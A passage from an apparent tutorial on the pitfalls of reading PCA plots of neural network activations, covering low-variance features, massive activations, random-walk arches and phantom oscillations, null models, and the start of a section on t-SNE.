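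## Why can a property the model uses be missing from the plot?

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but a model can depend heavily on a direction along which they vary very little. If a later layer had read truth in the eight-point example, the plot would still have left it out. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), a paper on compressing transformers, expresses the problem as a product:

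$$\text{importance} = \text{variance} \times \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is how strongly the output reacts when the activation moves a fixed distance along the direction. PCA takes no account of it.

Suppose a layer takes two independent numbers, $a$ with a standard deviation of 10 and $b$ with a standard deviation of 1, and computes $y = 0.1a + 10b$. In a PCA of $a$ and $b$, $a$ has 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. But $a$ contributes only $0.1^2 \times 100 = 1$ to the variance of $y$, while $b$ contributes $10^2 \times 1 = 100$. So $b$ accounts for 99% of the variance of $y$, even though PCA ranks it last.

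Real models can also rely on directions that hold little of the variance. After block 3 of GPT-2, two directions out of 768 hold 90% of the variance in the residual stream, but projecting the activations onto those two ruins the model's predictions. In Mistral, a larger model, the 128 directions with the most variance overlap by only 4% with the 128 that best predict the activations 16 blocks later.

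### An easy feature and a hard one

Nobody has a full list of the properties a language model computes, so it is hard to say what a plot of its activations has missed. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, got around this by training small networks on tasks they had designed themselves. Each network was a multilayer perceptron that received 32 binary inputs (an appendix gives 64) and answered two yes-or-no questions about them:

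$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2 .$$

The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is whether the sum of four other inputs is odd. Flipping any of the four flips the answer, so knowing only three of them doesn't help predict it. The remaining inputs are noise. The main experiments used four copies of the easy input, to match the four inputs of the hard feature, but a single copy gave much the same results.

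After training, the networks answered both questions perfectly on held-out data. The researchers then examined the penultimate layer, a vector of 64 numbers from which the final layer computes both answers. The two features play the same role here, since each determines one output through one set of weights. To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, the researchers used linear regression to predict the 64 numbers from the feature's value and calculated the share of the total variance that the regression explained.

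*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, puts that share of the variance at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. Since this variance grows with the square of the distance between group means, the easy groups are about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as far apart as the hard ones. The final layer can compensate for the smaller distance between the hard groups by using larger weights.

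The plot of PC1 against PC2 has two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature, marked by the shape of the points, has no visible effect on their position. Someone who saw only this plot would probably conclude that the network had learned just the easy feature.

The researchers also ran the network with only the top few components of this layer. With two components, it still got the easy feature right every time. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In separate plots, the hard feature appeared on PC3 when the network also learned one easy feature, and each additional easy feature moved it one component later, to PC6 when there were four. A model's estimate of a hidden state can likewise become visible only in later components. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a realistic model may use hundreds or thousands of features,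 so a complex feature could easily be missing from any ordinary plot.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network uses the 5% or ignores it. They took the average difference between activations with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to a trained network's activations. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every test item and left its answer about the other feature unchanged, except when they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the easy one, as one would expect if its two groups lie closer together.

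Language models show comparable imbalances. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variance at layer 25 of their model lay along the direction their truth probe had found. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across eight tasks. On four of them it was about 1% or less, while the highest-variance direction perpendicular to the probe's held between 28% and 43%. A PCA plot of those four tasks would mostly show something other than truth. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that on recent benchmarks PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and steering models, though in some tests of localisation it beat sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features.

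### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

The hard feature can be missing from the plot partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Even before training, a linear probe can read the easy feature from the penultimate layer with at least 98% accuracy. The network masters this feature almost at once, but the variance the feature explains keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard feature. Learning the hard feature therefore makes the easy one more dominant.

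To separate learning order from difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had mastered it, and then added the easy one. The gap in explained variance narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more.

The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several non-equivalent ways. For example, exclusive or (XOR) is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "at least one, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate quantities and produce different patterns in the activations. By contrast, when a feature is the value of one input, all its natural encodings are the same up to a linear transformation.

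A regression can miss intermediate quantities, such as the sum of four binary inputs. To work out whether the number of 1s is odd, a network might first count them and hold the count in one unit. The even counts 0, 2 and 4 occur in the ratio 1:6:1, so they average 2. The odd counts 1 and 3 are equally common, so they also average 2. Knowing whether the count is odd therefore explains none of that unit's variance, even though the network uses the count to compute the answer.

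Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by running the regression on all 16 possible patterns of the four inputs instead of on the hard feature's value. Any function of the four inputs is linear in that larger set of labels. A large gap still remained when the network had learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap vanished, and in some cases slightly reversed in favour of the hard inputs. Removing the gap took both the larger set of labels and learning the hard feature first, and both require knowing in advance which feature to look for.

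Factors other than difficulty also affect how much variance a feature explains. Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks got both right. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features reported earlier tended to explain more variance. The number of possible answers also had an effect. Near the output of transformers trained on simple English sentences, a noun's identity explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural.

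### When PC1 is the length of the vector

Sometimes the first principal component (PC1) reflects no feature of the input that a researcher would think to colour by. For example, activations may all point in roughly the same direction but differ in length. If their lengths average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, the variance along the shared direction is 900. Deviations of about 0.1 radians from that direction add only about 100 more. PC1 then accounts for about 90% of the variance, and a point's score on it is essentially the length of its vector.

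In Lee's plot of Gemma 3 at layer 12, for example, PC1 was almost entirely vector length. The statements did not form four stable clusters by label at any of the four layers plotted, and coherent statements did not stand apart from the others. Yet a linear probe on the layer-12 activations distinguished coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.69 on families of statements left out of its training data. At layer 18, where Lee's probes performed best, the first two components still accounted for 74.4% of the variance. Lee had standardised every coordinate before fitting the probes, which kept the largest coordinates from dominating.

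Most transformers also have a normalisation step before each attention layer or MLP that discards much of the information about an activation's length, so doubling the whole vector would leave what the layer receives almost unchanged. Length still matters in the residual stream, because a longer vector changes direction less when a layer adds something to it. But if PC1 consists of length, we can learn little from it about what the next layer receives.

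### One token against two thousand

Length can dominate a plot for another reason if the data include the first token of each text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in the activation vectors of many models are thousands of times larger than the typical entry. They call these entries massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single number. In LLaMA2-7B, the median entry is about 0.2 in size and the largest about 2,600. The massive activations always occur in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly at layer 2 and persist until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them.

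One such token can determine PC1. Let $M$ be the squared length of its vector and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that without centring, the first axis holds at least

$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

of the total, where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the long one. The reason is that projecting every vector onto the direction of the long one already gives a sum of squares of $M + \alpha R$, and the best direction cannot do worse.

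If a text has 2,048 tokens and the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, then $M/R = 10{,}000/2{,}047 \approx 4.9$, and the first axis holds at least 83% of the total, even with $\alpha = 0$. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.8%. Centring hardly changes these shares, because one token in 2,048 barely moves the mean. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the first token's length jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models.

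Plotting many texts together does not weaken the effect, because every text has a first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump to a single layer, after which the first token's vector points in almost the same direction regardless of the text. The first tokens therefore lie far out along one line in the plot, which produces the squashing that Ning and colleagues saw.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives PC1's share of the variance throughout Pythia-160M, a small language model, for 65,705 activations from 88 articles. For comparison, it gives the range for three untrained copies with random weights.

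| Stage | PC1, trained | PC1, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The model therefore learns this concentration, which nearly disappears when the final normalisation rescales the vectors. The concentration also rises and falls in the layers where massive activations usually appear and disappear.

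Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by cancelling what the first MLP adds to the first token. The first token's vector was then at most twice as long as the others, and the variance no longer collapsed onto one direction. The spike also depends on the model's design. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a largest entry of 17,536 in Pythia-410M, but only 378 in a version with gated attention, which can scale down what an attention layer contributes. Two models may therefore give very different raw PCA plots for reasons unrelated to the property used to colour the points.

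The model needs these entries to be large, but it does not need their variation from one text to the next. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's ability to predict text collapsed. When they instead replaced the four with their average values, performance changed by at most a few hundredths of a point.

PCA responds to that variation. Across 100 texts, the largest entry by magnitude averaged 2,557 (standard deviation 141) and the second largest averaged −1,507 (standard deviation 83). Their combined variance is $141^2 + 83^2 \approx 26{,}800$. If the other 4,094 entries have standard deviations of around 0.5, as the ones Sun and colleagues sampled did, they add only about 1,000. So even in a centred plot of first tokens alone, roughly 95% of the variance would come from fluctuations that the model does not need.

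### Centring, rescaling and dropping tokens

Some coordinates are large at ordinary tokens too. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one to five coordinates dominated the usual measures of similarity between activations in BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, similarities computed from the remaining 767 explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. The dominant coordinates, which the paper calls "rogue dimensions", correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Setting them to zero did not have a correspondingly large effect on the models' predictions.

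Rogue dimensions and massive activations are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues found 10 coordinates that were large at many tokens in one LLaMA2 model and 25 in another. None of these coordinates had massive activations.

The right correction depends on what is distorting the plot. Centring removes an offset that all points share, such as XLNet's 180, but it doesn't fix a coordinate that varies widely or a token that lies far from the rest. Dropping the first token is enough for LLaMA2-13B, but LLaMA2-7B also requires dropping the first full stop or line break. Dropping only a special start-of-text symbol is not enough, because ordinary tokens can also develop very long vectors when they come first. The vast majority did so when Ning and colleagues gave LLaMa each token of its vocabulary as the first and only input.

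Scaling every vector to length 1 keeps the first token in the plot without letting it dominate, but erases any information that the length carried. It also fails when one coordinate dominates every vector, because that coordinate still dominates after scaling. Standardising each coordinate fixes this. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardisation, similarities between activations agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality in the later layers disappeared. However, standardising also enlarges coordinates that contain only noise.

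First tokens probably also explain much of the GPT-2 result at the start of this section, where two directions held 90% of the variance. If a caption reports a similar figure for a language model's middle layers, it is worth checking whether the researchers left the first tokens in.

### Four dimensions that work until the data change

Researchers can test whether a projection has kept the information the model uses by running the model on the projected vectors. This test is stricter than explained variance, but its result also depends on the data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Its second attention layer does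 this by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position.

The researchers took keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and found the directions along which these vectors varied most. They plotted the vectors on two of these directions and coloured them by nesting depth. The plot showed a clear pattern, which suggested a sensible algorithm for matching brackets. They then ran the model with its keys and queries projected onto the top few directions.

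With as few as four dimensions, the reduced model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the reduced model's predictions differed considerably. Even with eight dimensions, the reduced model failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. The reduced vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the model needs for unfamiliar strings.

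Larger models trained to complete Java code gave similar results. Reduced versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest where the model had to be exact, such as when closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. Reducing a single attention head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java, and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because human-written code also contains other cues to which bracket comes next.

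Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The directions were fitted to training data, so fitting them to more varied data might narrow it. But some features may matter for generalisation and still account for little variance even in varied data, like the hard feature in the earlier experiments. A projection can therefore pass a test on familiar data and still lack something the model uses on other data.

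### Computing on encrypted numbers

In principle, a system's activations can show almost nothing about what it computes. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate this in the 2025 paper with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. The simplest form of RSA encryption allows this for multiplication. In a toy version, a number $m$ is encrypted as the remainder of $m^3$ after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives $8 \times 31 = 248$, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. That is also the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4.

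Fully homomorphic schemes extend this to any circuit built from additions and multiplications. They also add randomness, so the same number is encrypted differently each time. A network that worked this way could compute a property correctly at every step, but a PCA plot coloured by that property would show no pattern, and a linear probe would fail as well. Only a highly nonlinear decoder with the right key could recover the property from the activations.

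We have little reason to expect ordinary training to produce anything as extreme as homomorphic encryption, which is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need to compute efficiently pushes networks towards simpler formats, in which the activations reflect the computation more closely. They also stress that high-variance features are real. In their experiments, the easy feature did control one of the network's answers, but it wasn't the only feature that mattered.

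The bias towards easy features also varies between networks, and sometimes it reverses. Lampinen and colleagues trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object. In plain convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance. In ResNets, which have connections that skip layers, shape explained the most, although it was the slowest to learn. Adding two irrelevant objects to each image and reducing the answers to two classes per property made colour and texture explain the most variance again. In the multilayer perceptrons, the hard feature could explain slightly more variance than the easy one if training combined the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units. This happened only at the very end of training, and the transformers they tested kept their usual bias even with dropout. The researchers expect large models to behave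 more like the networks at earlier stages, when the easy features still dominated, because developers rarely train such models to full convergence.

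## Which curves does PCA produce by itself?

PCA turns almost any sequence of gradually changing vectors into smooth arcs and loops, even if every change is random. This affects plots of training checkpoints, successive layers and token positions, because each point tends to lie close to the one before it. Colouring the points by time or depth then gives a smooth gradient along the curve, whatever the network was doing.

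The standard example is a random walk, which starts at zero and adds one random step after another. A walk in two dimensions looks like a scribble, but when a walk has thousands of dimensions, a plot of its first two principal components shows a neat arch from one side to the other.

### Steps at right angles

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.016 in magnitude, so each step of a random walk is nearly perpendicular to every other step.

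Two such steps, each of length 1, form an L with points at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. PC1 runs parallel to the line from the first point to the last and holds 75% of the variance. The corner lies to one side of that line, so PC2 holds the other 25% and even three points form a small arch.

Longer walks bend for the same reason. By Pythagoras, two points $m$ steps apart lie at a distance of $\sqrt{m}$, so the midpoint of the walk is about 71% as far from the start as the end is. It would be 50% as far if the walk were straight, so the midpoint must lie off the line between the start and the end.

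### From running sums to cosines

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derive the full shape. Their walk has $n$ steps in $d$ dimensions:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t .$$

The steps $\xi_t$ are independent, with mean zero and an average squared length of 1. The positions are the rows of a matrix $X$, and the steps are the rows of $R$. Each position is a running sum of steps, so $X = S^{-1}R$, where $S^{-1}$ has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it. Its inverse, $S$, recovers the steps by subtracting each position from the next.

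PCA would normally use the $d \times d$ covariance matrix. It is easier here to use the $n \times n$ matrix of dot products between centred positions, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor and whose eigenvectors give the scores directly. With $C$ for the operation that subtracts the mean, this matrix is

$$X_c X_c^\top = C S^{-1} R R^\top S^{-\top} C \approx C S^{-1} S^{-\top} C .$$

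The approximation works because $RR^\top$ contains the dot products between steps. These are about 1 for a step with itself and about 0 for two different steps, so $RR^\top$ is close to the identity matrix. The right-hand side then contains nothing random, so every long walk in enough dimensions gives the same plot, apart from mirror images.

The remaining task is to find the eigenvectors. The inverse of $S^{-1}S^{-\top}$ is $S^\top S$, which has 2 on the diagonal, $-1$ on either side of it and 0 elsewhere, except in one corner. Each row is the row above shifted by one place. If the rows also wrapped around at the edges, the matrix would be circulant, and the eigenvectors of circulant matrices are sines and cosines. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the difference at the edges stops mattering as the walk gets longer. Away from the edges, one can check this by applying the matrix to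 a cosine:

$$2\cos\theta t - \cos\theta(t-1) - \cos\theta(t+1) = 2(1-\cos\theta)\cos\theta t .$$

The result is the same cosine multiplied by a constant. After centring, the free ends of the walk allow the frequencies $\theta = \pi k/n$, so component $k$ goes through $k$ half-waves between start and finish. Inverting the constant gives its eigenvalue:

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left(1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2} .$$

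Since $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the eigenvalues add up to about $n^2/6$. Component $k$ therefore holds a share of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance.

| Component | Share of variance | Running total | Score over the course of the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 60.8% | 60.8% | Half a wave: from one side to the other |
| PC2 | 15.2% | 76.0% | One wave: out and back |
| PC3 | 6.8% | 82.7% | One and a half waves |
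| PC4 | 3.8% | 86.5% | Two waves |

Twelve components are enough for 95%, no matter how many thousands of dimensions the walk had available.

The score of point $t$ on component $k$ is proportional to $\frac1k\cos(\pi k t/n)$. A plot of two components therefore shows a Lissajous curve, the path of a point whose two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, PC1 against PC2 is a parabola. PC1 against PC3 is an S-shaped curve, and PC2 against PC3 is a ribbon that crosses itself once. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these curves.

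The spacing of the points is misleading too. PC1 follows a cosine, which is flat at its ends, so the middle third of the steps covers half of PC1's range, while the first and last thirds cover a quarter each. The path appears to start slowly, speed up and then gradually slow down, although every step had the same length.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires steps that have no preferred direction on average and that spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Their exact distribution doesn't matter. In practice, fewer dimensions are enough, and a walk of 250 steps in 25 dimensions shows a recognisable arch.

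Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also change the walk. If each step includes part of the previous step, as in training with momentum, the components are still waves, and in a finite walk the first components account for slightly more of the variance. If a force pulls the walk back towards the centre, the components are again waves, but their variances become more equal. With the strongest pull, each point is independent of the one before, and the variances differ only by chance. The curves therefore depend on each point retaining something of the previous point.

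A steady drift adds something real, and PC1 picks it up, while the later components continue to trace waves. Even a small drift soon dominates. If every step includes a push of length $\mu$ in a fixed direction, comparing the two sums of squares gives PC1 a share of at least about

$$\frac{n\mu^2}{n\mu^2+2} .$$

For 1,000 steps and a push one tenth as long as the random part, this is 83%.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the weights of two image classifiers during training, a linear model and the much larger ResNet-50. The variances resembled those of a random walk with drift. We can therefore learn little about training in particular from the fact, noticed by earlier researchers, that the first two components hold most of the variance of a training run.

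### Layers and token positions

The residual stream is a running sum too. If 32 layers each added a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction, a plot of the stream after each layer would be an arch with the middle layers at its top. PC2 rises and falls even in a random walk, so an arch doesn't by itself show that the model has one behaviour that builds up with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades, though people have read such plots that way. Real layers add vectors of different lengths, which makes the arch lopsided, but a random walk with the same step lengths would be lopsided too.

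*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes structured, curving paths through the layers, which straighten as the distance between successive layers grows. These paths come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each vector into two numbers and then reconstructs the vector from them. The cosine result does not cover nonlinear methods such as this one, so a fair test would be to train the same autoencoder on random walks with matching step lengths.

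*Representations in Motion* (2026) takes a safer approach. It includes PCA plots for all 32 layers of a Llama model on tasks such as lying and sycophancy, but uses them only as illustrations and computes every angle in the full space. Those angles still need a baseline. In a random walk that starts at zero, the cosine between positions $t-1$ and $t$ is about $\sqrt{(t-1)/t}$, which rises from 0.71 at the second step to 0.98 at the thirty-second. A finding that the residual stream turns less and less in later layers could therefore reflect only this property of random walks.

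For token positions, the explained variance can rule out the simplest random walk. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked a language model's positional embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each place in the text. Their PCA plots turned into Lissajous curves as training progressed. By training step 6,400, PC1 explained 94.2% of the variance, far more than the 61% expected from a long random walk without drift. A walk with a small drift remains possible. With 1,024 positions, the drift formula gives 94% when the drift per step is only about 0.18 times the size of a random step.

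### Phantom oscillations and horseshoes

Smoothness can produce waves without a running sum. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) studies systems on a grid whose statistics are the same at every site and whose edges wrap around. The covariance between two sites then depends only on their separation, so the covariance matrix is again circulant and its eigenvectors are waves. The variance of each component is the average squared strength of its wave in the data. In smooth data, slow waves are the strongest, so PCA ranks them first. Word co-occurrence counts can have a similar symmetry.

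Park's analysis also shows why a wave can still be meaningful. In one of his examples, a model of particles that multiply or die out, the wave of zero frequency measures the average density of particles, which distinguishes survival from extinction. The symmetry determines the component's shape, but its variance depends on the system's behaviour.

Neuroscientists call the misleading cases phantom oscillations, after Maxwell Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. Dyer and Kording explain in their commentary that Shinn found oscillating components in signals that are smooth or slightly shifted in time but do not oscillate. They trace the smoothness effect to 1992 work on photographs, where neighbouring points tend to be similar. They also warn that jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations, has found rotations that do not exist.

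The effect of shifts is easiest to see with a single bump. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, scaled by its own factor $a_i$. The data then have one dimension. Now let neuron $i$ respond slightly early or late, by $\tau_i$. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* expands the response as

$$a_i z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i z(t) + a_i\tau_i z'(t) .$$

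The second term adds a new dimension, whose time course is the slope of the bump, first positive and then negative. The next term adds the curvature, which changes sign twice. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components for the animal's decision closely resembled the slope and curvature of the first, so they are probably artefacts of pooling neurons from different sessions. The same could happen with a language model if a researcher lines up many prompts by token position and the important word comes a token or two earlier in some of them.

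Ecologists found the same curves much earlier and call them the arch or horseshoe effect. Suppose they compare sites up a mountainside by the species that grow there. The bottom site may already share no species with one halfway up, so its measured difference from the top site can't be any larger. Because measured difference stops growing with distance, a straight line of sites appears as a curve. In genetics, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed in 2008 that waves appear in maps of principal components even when genetic similarity simply declines with geographic distance. Researchers had previously interpreted such waves as traces of ancient migrations.

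### When the turning point is real

Some arches are informative. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained 24 small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in their input. Each model's rules came from a fixed list of $M$ rules, with a different $M$ for each model. A model can memorise the list or use ridge regression, which also works for new rules. For intermediate values of $M$, the models first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it towards the memorised solution.

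The researchers represented each checkpoint by its predictions on 512 sequences, 8,192 numbers in all, and ran PCA on all the models' checkpoints together. The paths for intermediate $M$ curved out and back along PC2. Carroll and colleagues know about Lissajous curves, and say they treat the turn as meaningful only because a separate measurement agrees with it. Each turn coincided with that model's smallest errors on new rules, which came at step 2,570 of 150,000 for $M=16$, step 9,200 for $M=64$ and step 14,700 for $M=128$.

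The position of the curves also supports this. Carroll and colleagues projected the ideal ridge and memorising solutions onto the same plane, which had been fitted without them. The paths for intermediate $M$ bent towards the ridge solution. Models with very few rules went straight to the memorised solution, and those with 362 or more went to ridge regression and stayed there. PC2 also depended mostly on predictions after only a few examples, where the two solutions differ most. I would be surprised if a random walk reproduced all of this.

 

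The choice of checkpoints still affects the curves, which looked quite different when the researchers used only evenly spaced checkpoints instead of concentrating them early in training. PC1 tends to follow how much a model has changed rather than how long it has trained. If most of the change happens in a short window, the turn on PC2 tends to fall within that window. A turn can therefore show when a real stage of development happened, even if nothing in the model reversed direction.

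*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) applies PCA to the errors that several language models made on individual tokens during training. Each model's path through the plot pivots when the model abruptly gets better at using earlier text, except for the path of a single-layer model. That model cannot form the attention heads thought to be responsible for the improvement, and it does not improve in this way. If PCA alone produced the pivot, it should have appeared in the single-layer model too.

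### Proton and neutron numbers on a helix

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) face the same question in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, with data that are ordered, but not in time. They trained small networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from their numbers of protons and neutrons. Each network learns a separate embedding for each proton count and each neutron count. In the first three principal components, these embeddings lie along a helix, in numerical order.

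The researchers give two reasons why this is not a phantom oscillation. The first is that the network still predicts well when they keep only a few components of its embeddings or activations. This is weak evidence against a phantom oscillation, because the first few components of a random walk also preserve most of its shape. A network that relied on any smooth ordering of the numbers could therefore pass the same test.

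Their other argument, based on the details of the plots, is better. Phantom oscillations have a different frequency in each component, with the slowest first. The embeddings also separate even numbers from odd ones along the third component, and even and odd alternate at every step, which is the fastest oscillation possible. In a random walk of 118 steps, one for each proton number, the fastest component would come last and hold about 0.01% of the variance. Smoothness can't explain why the even-odd split comes third, but physics can, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs, and many properties of a nucleus depend on whether their numbers are even.

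The helix is harder to judge because it is smooth. A regular helix needs two components that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas the components of a random walk all have different frequencies. But Kitouni and colleagues fitted their helix to the part of the plot that looked most like one, and a short stretch of many curves would look like a helix. The comparison between tasks is more convincing. The helix appeared only in networks that predicted binding energy, while networks that only had to return the proton and neutron numbers showed no particularly interesting structure. PCA was the same in every case, so the difference must come from what the networks learned.

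The numerical order is also a finding. The design does not tie the embedding of 50 to that of 51, so any similarity between neighbours must come from training. Kitouni and colleagues measured how often consecutive numbers were in order along the first component. Networks that had them in order more often made smaller errors on nuclei they had not seen, but errors on the training data showed no such relationship. Once neighbours are similar, however, PCA produces smooth curves by itself, so a curve adds little to the evidence of order.

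### Random data with the right smoothness

A null model for an ordered plot must be as smooth as the real data. A common test shuffles the values of each coordinate independently and runs PCA again. This destroys the similarity between neighbours, so even a pure random walk passes the test. For a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, PC1 holds about 61% of the variance before shuffling and about 0.2% afterwards. The test correctly detects that the points are not independent, but this is already known for checkpoints and layers. Shuffling the colours has the same weakness.

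Better null models keep more of the original.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a difference from it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with matched steps | The lengths of the steps | The directions of the steps are organised |
| The same steps in a new order | Every step, and so the total drift | The order of the steps matters |
| Phase-randomised copies | The strength of each frequency | Something happens at a particular time |

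The choice between the first two matters when a path drifts. A path with only a constant push differs from a matched random walk, whose steps point in all directions, but not from a copy of itself with the steps reordered.

To make a phase-randomised copy, the analyst breaks each coordinate into waves, shifts every wave by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. The copy is as smooth as the original, but its events no longer happen at the same times. If all coordinates get the same shifts, the explained variances don't change, so this version can only test timing. To test the variances, the analyst must use different shifts for each coordinate. The method treats the series as a loop, so if a path ends far from where it began, the analyst must first remove its trend.

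Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, show how much comparison with a matched random walk can change a conclusion. They searched for a single input vector that makes a language model reproduce a given text, then extended the text token by token and recorded how the vector moved. For one text of 1,000 tokens, two principal components held 65.7% of the variance. That is a large share, but a random walk with equal steps would give 76%.

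They then counted the components needed for 99% of the variance, both in the real paths and in random walks with the same step lengths. In the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, the real paths needed 13.1 components on average and the random walks 14.7. With 1.7 billion parameters, the figures were 33.2 and 40.6. Much of the apparent simplicity of these paths would therefore appear in any running sum. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the real paths needed more components than the random walks, 82.8 compared with 51.3.

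The larger model's short and long steps also came in runs. The lengths of successive steps had a correlation of 0.44, compared with about zero after reordering. In the two smallest models, the correlation was about zero even in the original order. Tarasov and colleagues also tried a perfectly smooth curve as a null model, but every real path differed from it, so this comparison did not distinguish between the models.

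Colours need similar care, because two smooth quantities often correlate strongly by chance. Maps of the cortex have this problem because neighbouring regions are alike. *Neurophysiological signatures of cortical micro-architecture* tests the correlations between its PC1 map and other maps with "spin tests", which rotate one map at random over the surface, preserving its smoothness. For a sequence of checkpoints, the closest equivalent is to slide the colours along the path, wrapping them around at the end, instead of shuffling them.

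A second training run can help check whether PCA alone produced an arch, without any simulation. If the axes come from one random walk, an independent walk projected onto them shows no arch, because its steps point in unrelated directions. An arch that reappears when the second run is projected onto the first run's axes is therefore evidence that the two runs share something. The check is weaker for layers, where the second path usually comes from another prompt to the same model. Each layer may add much the same vector whatever the prompt, in which case the arch will reappear even if the vectors from different layers are unrelated.

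## How do t-SNE and UMAP plots differ from PCA plots?

PCA computes each dot's position from a fixed formula. t-SNE and UMAP find each activation's close neighbours in the full space, then move the dots until neighbouring activations have neighbouring dots. This can reveal groups that PCA leaves in its later components, but the distances between dots, the sizes of groups and the gaps between them no longer have a fixed meaning.

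### How t-SNE arranges the dots

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. The method begins by turning distances into probabilities. For each activation $x_i$, every other activation $x_j$ gets a probability of counting as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

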